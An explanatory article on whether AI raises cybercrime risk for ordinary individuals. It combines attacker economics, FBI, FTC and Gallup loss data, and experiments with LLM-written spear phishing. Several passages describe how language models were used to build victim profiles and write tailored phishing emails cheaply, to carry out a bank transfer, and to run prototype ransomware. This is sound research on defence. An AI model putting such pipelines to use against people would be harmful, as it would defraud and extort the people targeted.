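# Which AI cyber threats change the risk faced by ordinary individuals

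## How attackers decide whom to attack

Cybercrime against individuals is theft, fraud or extortion carried out over a network, whether by email, text message, telephone, a dating site, or software on the victim's own phone or computer. Much of it depends more on deception than on technical skill. In phishing, for instance, the criminal poses as a bank or delivery firm in a message to get the recipient to give up a password or make a payment. Artificial intelligence affects nearly every stage of these crimes. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a plausible message to a named person, keep up a conversation for weeks, or sort through a stolen mailbox. Other AI systems can copy a voice or face, or find flaws in software. How much this raises the risk for people without special wealth, office or access depends on which crimes are profitable, and the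 research on that question predates these tools.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley observed that most internet users appear to get through each year unharmed, even though most people are careless about online security. People reuse the same password almost everywhere, and in one survey the paper cites, 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date. If security is only as good as its weakest link, careless people ought to lose money all the time. Herley later asked in *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?"

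Herley calculated in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that, when the internet had about two billion users, even two million full-time criminals would each have faced a thousand of them. Nobody can give that many people individual attention, so attackers have to choose. A high-value target is a person or organization worth an attacker's individual effort, such as a company treasurer, a dissident or a visible holder of large cryptocurrency balances. An ordinary individual is a person whose wealth, job or access gives an attacker no special reason to single them out. Nearly everyone is ordinary in this sense. Herley (2010) pointed out in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average amount.

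### What makes an attack pay

A criminal who wants money has three hurdles to clear in Herley's account: choosing whom to attack, succeeding (getting hold of a password, a machine or the victim's trust), and cashing out. Cash-out means turning that access, or the victim's consent, into money the attacker can keep. The whole sequence is worth running only if

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attack and C the average cost. The average runs over every attempt, failures included, and C covers the expense of finding victims and of cashing out. A criminal who tries a thousand people at a dollar each and takes $500 from one of them has lost $500.

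Herley argues that online crime must cost criminals something, because otherwise they would attack every target continuously and spam would drown out all other traffic.

Trying dogs' names as bank passwords can earn an attacker very little, even if some customers use them. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, that a program can find the dog's name of 1% of customers on social networks, and that it can find the bank username of 1%. Multiplying the three gives one open account for every million people attacked. Since so simple a trick would occur to other people too, they also suppose that 100 attackers find the same account and share what is in it. If the account holds $100, each attacker gets one dollar per million people attacked. The percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes they are independent, but making any one of them ten times higher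 would raise each attacker's share to only ten dollars.

A customer with a weak password escapes attack because most other customers chose stronger ones. Florêncio and Herley describe this as a defense that depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, so careless customers benefit from the care others take. It protects her only while attackers have no easy way to tell her apart from the rest.

In a scalable attack, the total cost rises far more slowly than the number of people attacked. Herley writes this as C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), meaning that attacking 2N people costs far less than twice as much as attacking N. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to N because each additional person takes work. The per-target cost is what the attacker spends on each additional person in labor, computing and delivery.

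Spam is one of the most scalable crimes. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Economics of Spam*, quotes researchers who infiltrated the Storm network of hijacked computers and tracked almost 350 million messages over 26 days. The messages produced 28 sales worth $2,731.88 in total, or less than a thousandth of a cent per message. Herley calculated that, at the minimum wage, roughly the same sum would pay for a criminal to spend one hour on each of 386 people.

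Phishing works better when it is personalized. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of recipients fell for a generic phishing email and 72%, or 4.5 times as many, fell for one that used personal information. That does little to offset the advantage of a rival who reaches almost a million times as many people. A spammer earning what the Storm campaign earned could afford to spend only about $0.00002 more per message to get the improvement. An attacker who works by hand therefore needs victims worth far more than the average, and a way to identify them. A scalable attacker doesn't need to choose victims. "In that case, you attack everyone as often as possible," Herley told an audience in 2010, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

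### Finding the few who will pay

A viable target is a person who would fall for the attack and yield more money than it costs. Attackers can't see from outside who is viable, and wealth is a poor guide. Herley notes in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that anyone can look up the hundred richest people in the world, but attacking them doesn't reliably make money, because the thief still has to get the money out.

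Suppose a share d of the population is viable, each viable target brings a net gain G, and each wasted attempt costs C. Attacking everybody then pays only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1 person in 100 is a viable target, an attacker profits only when the gain from a success exceeds 99 times the cost of an attempt. If a tailored approach costs $10 in labor, each success has to bring in more than $990. If a program does the same work for ten cents, the threshold falls to $9.90, so automation could make it profitable to attack ordinary individuals who weren't worth approaching before.

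When attacking everybody loses money, the attacker has to select people by visible signs such as their address or occupation. Selection works badly when victims are rare, for the reason that a good medical test gives mostly false alarms when the disease is rare. Imagine signs so telling that, where 1 person in 100 is viable, anybody who shows them is 90% likely to be viable. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence, gives

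P(viable | signs) = d·L / (d·L + 1 − d)

Here L is how many times more common the signs are among viable people than among everyone else. If d = 0.01 and the result is 0.9, then L = 891. The table uses this value of L for ten million people, assuming that every viable person shows the signs.

| Viable people | Viable people with the signs | Others with the signs | Chance that a person with the signs is viable |
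|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 11,111 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,212 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,222 | 8.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 11,223 | 0.88% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, while the number of real prospects falls a thousandfold. Herley gives 0.09% for the last row, which is about ten times too low, and *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the version printed in *Communications of the ACM*, repeats the error. He used d·L in place of the full formula for both cases, but that approximation works only when d·L is far below 1. At a probability of 90%, it gives L = 90 instead of 891. His conclusion still holds, because signs that give a 90% probability at one density leave odds of about 112 to 1 against at the other.

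When viable people are rare, an attacker maximizing profit leaves most of them alone. Herley models an attacker who can rank a random viable person above a random non-viable person nine times out of ten, and who gains nine times the cost of a failed attempt from each success. If 1 person in 10 is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the viable people. If 1 in 100 is viable, it reaches only about 34% of them. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold.

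Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" explains that a far-fetched email about West African riches saves the scammer labor by putting off everyone except the most credulous, since each reply leads to hours of correspondence. A scammer whose correspondence takes almost no effort has less need to put doubters off.

### Cash-out and the money mule

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argue that the hard part for an attacker with a working bank password is moving the money out irreversibly. In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and most banks refund everything. A bank that promises full refunds cannot let a password alone trigger an irreversible transfer, because a dishonest customer could send money to a second account, claim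 fraud and collect the refund. The transfers a thief can make with a stolen password are therefore ones the bank can undo, while a cashier's check or a Western Union payment requires a person with identification and a signature.

Thieves get around this with a money mule, who accepts the stolen money into a personal account and sends it on. Many mules think they have found a job they can do from home. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief. The bank then discovers the fraud, refunds the victim and takes $9,000 back from the mule. The mule has lost the $8,100 that the thief gained, so in effect the thief has robbed the mule, who is usually an ordinary individual too. If the mule's account is empty, a bank bears the loss.

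Most mules complete only one transfer, so thieves need nearly as many mules as they have accounts to empty. Passwords are far easier to get. One network of infected computers, Torpig, yielded 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The network equipment maker Cisco put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mule capacity as high as 10,000 to 1. Low asking prices also suggest that passwords are more plentiful than mules. One set of credentials to accounts worth $10 million was offered for $500. Florêncio and Herley warn that such offers prove little, since nobody had observed a completed sale. Still, a thief who could easily empty a $5,000 account would be unlikely to offer it for $5.

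All of this evidence is more than a decade old and covers only the bank accounts of American consumers. Newer work agrees with it but adds limited support. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a recurring finding that criminals can get accounts and traffic cheaply and in any quantity, while channels for extracting money are scarce and slow to expand. Much of its support comes from older studies of spam, in which a handful of banks processed most of the payments. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) follows nine fraud communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network, up to January 2026. It finds that laundering, including the management of money mules, still has its own community at the end of the chain. This is good evidence that cash-out remains specialist work, but it shows little about how scarce the specialists are.

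The argument applies only to transfers that the account holder never approved. In an authorized payment scam, the thief deceives the victim into sending the money personally. The thief needs no password, and the bank can point to a genuine instruction from its own customer, so the victim bears the loss, as the mule did in the $9,000 example.

### Broad and deep at once

In Herley's world, ordinary individuals got junk mail and treasurers got personal attention. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models (LLMs) will end that division. Until now, they write, a criminal could go broad, with one crude attack on millions of people, or deep, with patient work on a single rich target. Tailored attacks took so much human effort that the average person had no need to worry about them. Their model of an attacker's return is a single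 line:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a software flaw. Tailoring an attack to each victim raises the profit per exploit, but it kept the number of victims small as long as people did the tailoring. If a program does it, both the profit per exploit and the number of victims can rise. The cost of developing an exploit also falls, so software with only a few thousand users becomes worth attacking.

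Carlini and colleagues support the claim with demonstrations. In one, a model found flaws in obscure browser extensions, and in another, a model discovered an affair in a company's old email. They concede that some of the attacks were too expensive to run widely at early-2025 prices, but their argument depends on models getting cheaper and better. A later small model cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 did at launch, and it was better at finding passwords in email.

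*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) extends the argument to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. Gangs had come to prefer large organizations, with average payouts above $2 million, partly because skilled operators were scarce. The researchers measured a cost of about $0.70 in computing for their prototype to run a complete attack. They infer that small victims will now be worth attacking, but this relies on a forecast of the income from them.

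Herley's model predates these tools, but it implies that cheaper research and persuasion would help attackers choose victims and succeed without making it easier to turn an attack into money. The equation from Carlini and colleagues doesn't show the cost of this last step separately, because "profit per exploit" already subtracts it. In one of their experiments, a language model navigated a large bank's website and carried out the steps of a $500 transfer, at a cost of about $3. Yet on the live site a criminal would have been stuck, because the bank requires a second confirmation before it pays a new recipient. A thief who got past that would still have needed an account to receive the money and a mule to move it before the bank reversed the payment.

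At Cisco's ratio of 10,000 stolen logins for every money mule, a tool that doubled the supply of logins would not let thieves empty more accounts. They could choose accounts with more money, but that gain is limited because they prefer to keep transfers just under $10,000, the amount at which banks must file a report.

The argument that cashing out limits theft is strong for stolen bank passwords and weaker elsewhere. Recruiting a money mule takes persuasion, with a fake employer and an urgent task, and a language model could plausibly do that as well as it writes phishing emails. Cashing out also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Carlini and colleagues note that Bitcoin changed the economics of malicious software by making illicit transfers easier. When victims send the money themselves, persuading them accomplishes most of the cash-out, so AI that makes persuasion easier also makes cashing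 out easier.

The effect on ordinary individuals depends on the limiting step, the part of an attack whose cost or scarcity determines how many people are harmed. The same reasoning applies to how much each victim loses. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers asked experts how far AI would raise the ransoms that criminals collect from firms with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. The experts agreed that payments depend mainly on the victim's finances, backups and insurance, and they estimated modest increases even for very capable AI. No one has measured this effect, but the estimates are compatible with the forecast in *Ransomware 3.0*, since AI could add victims without adding much to what each one pays.

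How much AI helps with a particular attack depends on whether the step it makes easier was the one holding attackers back. A gang with more stolen passwords than it can use gains little from a better way of stealing them. But a program that can talk to victims helps a great deal if a gang has plenty of willing victims and too few people to talk to them.

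## What people lose to online crime, and how much of it involves AI

Complaint data cover only incidents that victims chose to report to an authority. A victimization survey asks a representative sample of people whether they were victims, whether or not they reported it. In the United States in 2025, losses reported to the FBI totaled $20.9 billion, while a Gallup survey estimated that adults lost about $68 billion. Most of the reasons for that gap also make it hard to say how much of the money criminals stole using AI.

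### What victims reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), it received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. FBI analysts give each complaint a single crime type, and the main types were these:

| Crime type | Complaints | Losses ($ million) | Loss per complaint |
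|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 8,649 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 3,047 | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | 2,135 | $44,700 |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | 1,315 | $19,500 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | 929 | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 798 | $24,600 |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 363 | $14,700 |
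| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 216 | $1,130 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 122 | $1,370 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 20,877 | $20,700 |

Investment fraud accounts for 41% of the losses. More than half of all losses, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency, which victims can send without a bank that might reverse the payment. Cryptocurrency was also involved in 71% of losses in the "personal data breach" category, which looks like a record of hacking. Phishing has the most complaints but very little recorded loss, partly because each complaint is given only one label. If a criminal uses a phished password to empty an account, the complaint may be recorded as another type of crime.

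Most of these crimes fall on individuals. Three types fall mainly on organizations: data breaches of companies ($435 million), ransomware ($32 million) and business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business contact's email to redirect a payment. Together these three account for $3.5 billion, or 17% of total losses, which leaves about $17.4 billion in losses from other crimes.

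That division is rough. The FBI's definition of business email compromise includes individuals who make wire transfers, such as home buyers. In March 2025 an older buyer in Missouri received wire instructions that seemed to come from the title company, and more than $1.3 million went to a criminal's account before the FBI got the money frozen. People aged 60 and over filed 4,566 complaints of this type, with losses of $568 million, some for themselves and some for a business. The ransomware figure greatly understates firms' losses because it leaves out lost business and repairs, and because some victims report no loss at all.

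The average loss of $20,700 per complaint doesn't describe an ordinary victim, because very large losses raise it. Among people aged 60 and over, 12,444 lost more than $100,000 each. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database of complaints. According to its March testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), it received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from about $12 billion in 2024. The FTC attributes the growth since 2020 largely to a sharp rise in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. In 2024, such losses made up 68% of the total reported by people aged 60 and over, according to Quartz (2026).

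The FTC and FBI totals can't be added together, because the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) passes reports to the FTC's database. Investment fraud is the largest category in both, and it makes up about half of the FTC's total.

### What a survey finds

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) is based on a survey of 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026, from a panel that Gallup recruits mostly by dialing random phone numbers. Gallup defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, and left out identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless someone had personally tricked the victim. Six percent of adults said they had lost money this way in 2025, which is about 15 million people, and another 4% said it had happened to someone else in their household.

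The median loss was $500, and half of the victims lost between $125 and $2,000. The mean was $5,578 because a few scams cost victims tens of thousands of dollars.

The scams that people described began in many ways, including a purchase on a website (17%), a phone call (15%), a social media post (12%) and a text message (10%). Half of the scams went on to use two or more ways of communicating. In 49% of cases the victim personally sent the money, most often through a payment app such as Zelle or PayPal (42% of those cases) or by credit or debit card (31%). Two-thirds of victims got nothing back.

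The FTC's complaints suggest different priorities than Gallup's percentages do. People reported losing the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency. Social media was the contact method with the largest losses, at over $2 billion in 2025. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) compares that figure with 2020. The two sources are compatible because Gallup counts scams, while the FTC adds up dollars. In Gallup's percentages, a $60 loan to a friend's hijacked account counts as much as a lost retirement fund.

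The survey's funders have an interest in some of these answers. Gallup worked with the Stop Scams Alliance, a coalition whose backers for this study include JPMorganChase, the American Bankers Association Foundation, AT&T, Meta and Match Group, which owns dating apps. A bank, a telephone company and a social network would each welcome a finding that scams start everywhere. Gallup states that the conclusions are its own, and it printed the main questions, which look neutral. The funding is a reason to be more careful with the findings on how scams start than with the number of victims.

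The share of adults who fell victim to scams did not differ by age, according to Gallup's own summary, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026). It was 7% among adults without a bachelor's degree and 4% among those with one. By ethnicity, it was 9% for Hispanic adults, 8% for Black adults and 5% for White adults. Poorer people were victims somewhat more often, and their losses more often caused hardship. Among victims' households earning under $80,000, 58% called the loss a moderate or severe hardship, compared with 46% of all victims' households.

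Older Americans apparently lose much more each time they fall victim to online crime, but don't fall victim more often, as one would expect if they have more savings to lose. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses to the FBI, more than any other age group. The loss per complaint rises steadily with age, from about $5,000 for people in their twenties to $17,700 for those in their forties and $38,500 for those over 60.

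### Where the $68 billion comes from

Gallup's headline numbers don't multiply out. If 15.1 million victims had each lost the mean of $5,578, the total would be $84 billion. The $5,578, however, averages every scam that respondents described, including those that happened to somebody else in the household. For the national total Gallup used only what respondents themselves had lost, a mean of $4,371:

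0.058 × 267,241,508 adults × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

(The first two terms give 15.5 million victims, slightly more than Gallup's 15.1 million, but the difference is much smaller than the sampling error.) For both averages to hold, the scams on other household members must have cost roughly $7,300 each. People probably don't hear about every $40 a spouse or parent loses, so the cases they can describe are the bigger ones.

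Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the total is $33 billion to $114 billion, which is very wide for a survey of more than 5,000 people. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, a 2011 paper by Florêncio and Herley, explains why estimates like this are so uncertain. A few people bear so much of the total loss that a representative sample of people isn't a representative sample of losses. In a survey of 1,000 adults, one person claiming to have lost $50,000 can add $10 billion to a national estimate. Nobody checks the claim, and exaggerations don't cancel out because no one can report a negative loss.

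Gallup's sample is five times as large, but each respondent still represents about 52,000 adults, so one person who reports losing $100,000 adds roughly $5 billion to the estimated total. The FBI counted 18,589 complainants who lost more than $100,000 in cases involving cryptocurrency. If only one such victim in five complained, there were about 93,000 of them, and a random sample of 5,173 adults would include about two. A sample with none would make the total too low by roughly $10 billion or more, and a sample with five would make it too high by at least $15 billion.

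The median doesn't have this problem, because an enormous loss moves it no further than a modest one. Its confidence interval runs from $350 to $500. The evidence that an ordinary victim loses a few hundred dollars is therefore much better than the evidence for the national total.

### Why complaints come to less

In Gallup's survey, victims reported 79% of scams to at least one organization, usually a bank (55%), but only 13% to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Among victims who didn't report, 75% thought reporting wouldn't get their money back, and 58% didn't know where to go.

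Victims are more likely to report larger losses. They reported 3% of scams under $125 to federal authorities, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. The last rate matters most because large losses make up most of the total. If a quarter of victims lost more than $2,000, a quarter between $500 and $2,000, and the rest $500 or less, then the top quarter must account for at least 86% of the money lost. Federal agencies should therefore receive reports of close to 20% of the $68 billion, or $13.6 billion. The FTC recorded $15.9 billion. The match is partly luck, since Gallup's interval is wide, and the FTC also receives reports from private bodies such as payment companies. Still, under-reporting alone would produce about the fourfold gap between $68 billion and $15.9 billion.

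Other estimates scale up the losses reported in complaints. The best known is $148.2 billion, from *The Scam Economy* (2026) by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. The federation multiplied the FBI's $20.877 billion by 7.1 because a 2017 Justice Department survey found that about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement (1 / 0.14 ≈ 7.1).

This extrapolation is shaky because it applies a reporting rate for victims to a sum of dollars, and people are more likely to report large losses. The 14% describes individuals who were defrauded, but the federation also applied it to the losses of firms, turning $3 billion of business email compromise into $21.6 billion. Another error makes the estimate too low, because the 14% includes victims who went to the local police and may not appear in the FBI's data. The federation calls its choice conservative, since some studies find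 reporting rates of 4% or 5%, which would imply multipliers of 20 or more. The FTC cites one such study, with a rate of 4.8%, and has said that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. That is an upper estimate, and the top of Gallup's interval for 2025 is well below it.

The federation also has a stake, as it is suing Meta over scam advertisements.

A survey in England and Wales, conducted mostly face to face, provides a check from outside the United States. The Office for National Statistics estimates that people there experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 reports directly, or roughly one for every 13 frauds estimated from the survey. Complaint counts there have also changed for reasons unrelated to crime. Reports from UK Finance, the banking trade body,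 rose by 79% to about a million, mainly because its members engaged more with the reporting system.

British losses are also small and uneven. The Office for National Statistics found that, in the survey for the year to March 2025, 70% of the frauds that caused a loss cost less than £250 and 1% cost £10,000 or more. Many of these are different crimes from the ones Gallup counted. The survey includes fraud with stolen card details, which banks usually refund, so in 79% of cases the offender never contacted the victim. This probably explains why the income pattern is the reverse of Gallup's. Households with more than £52,000 a year were more likely to be victims than households with less than £10,400, and people with degrees were more likely to be victims than people with no qualifications. Wealthier people have more cards and use them more, but that doesn't make them easier to deceive.

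### How much of it involves AI

In 2025 the FBI labeled AI-related complaints for the first time. It counted 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses.

| Crime type | AI-labeled complaints | Share of that type's complaints | AI-labeled losses ($ million) | Share of that type's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | 632.0 | 7.3% |
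| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 30.3 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | 1.2% | 19.5 | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | 19.0 | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 1.8% | 18.8 | 1.4% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | 12.6 | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | 10.3 | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | 7.1 | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.9 | 2.4% |

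Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in complaints labeled as involving AI. Among all other types of online crime, AI-labeled complaints account for about 2% of losses. The romance scam category includes the much-publicized calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to these "distress" scams.

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It can therefore miss a scam in which a chatbot wrote every message, if the victim never suspected it. It can also include scams in which no criminal used AI, such as those that used a fake "AI trading" program as bait. False promises about AI are common enough that the FTC has brought cases against companies for overstating how much money their AI products could make, and such promises suit investment fraud more than any other type. Nobody has published a count of how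 many of the 4,356 investment complaints mention AI only because it was the bait.

In a Gallup survey, 12% of the people who described a scam (about 57 of 472) said it included AI or a deepfake, meaning fabricated audio or video of a person. The share in the FBI's data is about a fifth as large, but the two aren't comparable because Gallup listed AI as an option, while people complaining to the FBI have to bring it up unprompted. Both groups were also guessing whether AI was involved.

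On one reading, AI plays a small part in frauds that would be thriving without it. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or 57% a year, and nearly all of that growth came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. From 2022 to 2025, losses grew by 27% a year. The early years had a pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom, so the slowdown doesn't show that AI had no effect, but the growth didn't need AI to get started. If this reading is right, losses should keep following the spread of cryptocurrency and social media advertising, and scams that depend on conversation should grow no faster than other fraud.

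The other reading is that the AI label captures only a fraction of actual use. The FBI leans this way, concluding that many victims don't realize how far AI is involved because investment fraud cost more than $8 billion while complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million. That doesn't follow, since the numbers would look the same if most scammers used no AI. Phishing provides better evidence, because language models can easily write plausible emails, yet only 0.4% of phishing complaints mention AI. Either phishers have ignored a tool well suited to their work, or recipients can't tell who wrote the email, and the second is much more plausible. If this reading is right, complaints should mention AI mostly when victims can see or hear it, such as a celebrity's face in a video, and the share should jump whenever people are asked about AI, as it did in Gallup's survey. AI should also let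 each scammer handle more victims, so scams that take long conversations should grow fastest.

Complaints for 2025 don't settle how much AI contributed to the rise in online crime. Government impersonation rose by 87%, investment fraud by 52%, fake technical support by 33% and romance fraud by 29%, and all of these take a lot of talking to victims. But identity theft also rose by 48% and credit card and check fraud by 46%, and a thief can use a stolen card number without talking to anyone.

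The undercount is probably real, but it doesn't show how much of the missing loss AI caused. The Consumer Federation of America also multiplies the AI losses by 7.1, which gives $6.3 billion. This assumes that AI was involved in unreported scams as often as complaints mention it, and it attributes every such loss to AI. For ordinary individuals, the relevant figure is the loss that would not have happened without AI. If AI was involved in half of Gallup's $68 billion, but nine in ten of those scams would have succeeded anyway, the extra loss is $3.4 billion. If it was involved in only 12%, but half of those scams would have failed without it, the extra loss is $4.1 billion. The share of AI scams that would have failed without AI can therefore matter more than a fourfold difference in how often criminals use it, but neither the FBI nor Gallup asked about that share.

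## Phishing messages personalized by language models

Personalized phishing, also called spear phishing, uses deceptive messages tailored to one recipient with information about that person. When people had to research and write each message, the technique made sense mainly against high-value targets, but a language model can now do both for a few cents. The effect on ordinary individuals depends on how much better these messages work than generic phishing, and on whether criminals find the improvement worth even a few cents. Most experiments measure the click rate, which is the share of recipients who follow the link in a test message, rather than the share who lose money.

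### An experiment on university staff

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026) describes the first large experiment on such messages. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent test emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's regular phishing training. Anyone who clicked reached a page that explained the exercise.

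Given only an email address, the researchers' program searched the web for it and read the first five results. Small language models that anyone can download then picked out facts about the person, condensed them into a profile, chose a plausible sender such as a conference organizer, and wrote the email. Preparing messages for 4,010 people took about 50 hours on one graphics processor. Renting the processor for that long would cost about $100, and the searches cost another $20, for a total of about $0.03 per message.

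The search found information on only 52% of the employees, even though universities publish a lot about their staff. The other 3,731 people could receive only generic mail. The researchers compared four kinds of message:

- The program wrote personalized emails to 3,310 people.
- A researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personalized emails to 100 people, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write.
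- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote one generic email, an invitation to a survey about the university's internal communication, which went to 2,165 people.
- Another 2,166 people received a generic password-reset email that the researchers had adapted from a template in the university's earlier phishing training.

| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized, automated | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
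| Personalized, hand-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, hand-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0% because they calculated it from emails sent and the other rates from emails delivered. The difference is small. The AI-written survey invitation did no better than the old password-reset template, so AI writing gave generic phishing no advantage. Messages did better when they used information about the recipient, and a person who spent seven minutes on each message used that information much better than the program did.

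### Comparing people who have a public profile

Czybik and colleagues report that personalization "almost triples" the click rate, but the generic emails went mostly to a different group of employees. Of the 3,653 people who received one, 3,106 (85%) had no public profile, and only 3.6% of these clicked, compared with 5.9% of those with a profile. Many of the addresses without a profile probably belong to accounts that nobody reads. About 17% of the generic emails sent to addresses without a profile never arrived, compared with 9% of those sent to people with one.

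The researchers randomly chose 600 people with profiles to receive generic emails, and this group is the fairer comparison. The table combines the results for the two generic emails and groups people by the length of the profile the program wrote about them.

| Public profile | Clicked on personalized | Clicked on generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
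| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. The factor was 1.5 compared with the AI-written generic email alone and 2.1 compared with the hand-written one. Only 32 people in the comparison group clicked, so the 1.8 estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.25 to 2.5.

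The password-reset email may also have been unusually easy to spot, because staff had seen similar ones in training. Two such exercises at the university in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. The personalized messages also had click rates 1.5 to 2 times as high as those.

Personalization had almost no effect on people with the longest profiles. Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift from their facts. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are often established academics, who regularly receive dubious conference invitations. Many of the automated emails were such invitations, so they may have recognized them. They don't seem to be more careful in general,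 because they clicked on generic mail about as often as everyone else. Either way, having only a little information online did not protect people.

The university warned its staff about the exercise a week before the first message and asked them to delete suspicious mail. Warnings reduce clicks, so unwarned people would probably have clicked more often on every kind of message. The warning may have reduced clicks on the familiar password-reset email more than on a personal invitation, which would make the ratio of the invitation's click rate to the reset email's too high, but no one tested this. The researchers also had the university's spam filter let all the test messages through, so the click rates apply only to messages that have already reached an inbox.

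### Why volunteers click more often

The high click rates cited in discussions of AI phishing come from *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, a study of 101 volunteers by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues. In the control group, 12% clicked on an email adapted from real spam. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that people had checked and edited.

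The volunteers were mostly students and researchers who had answered a flyer or a university email and would receive $5. They had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", with no mention of phishing. They had also told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made it easy for the AI to find the right person. Many of the messages offered research opportunities to people who were looking for them. The Braunschweig staff had not volunteered, knew that test phishing was coming, and included people who may hardly use their university email. These differences matter a lot, since even the crude spam sent to the control group got three times as many clicks from the volunteers as generic mail got from the staff.

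The volunteers' results are also imprecise because each group had only about 25 members. The 54% figure represents 14 of 26 people, with a confidence interval from 35% to 71%. The gain over the control group is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size could be anywhere from modest to very large.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI now matches human experts. But their experts wrote a single email for all 24 people in their group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. In 11 of the experts' emails, the link mistakenly covered a whole block of text, and 8 of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. In Braunschweig, where the human also tailored each message, the human did more than twice as well as the program. The choice of models may explain why the two results differ. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial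 model in 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used small models that were weaker even in 2024. Current models are far stronger than either, so automated messages may by now have closed much of the gap with the human's 24%, but no experiment of similar size has tested them.

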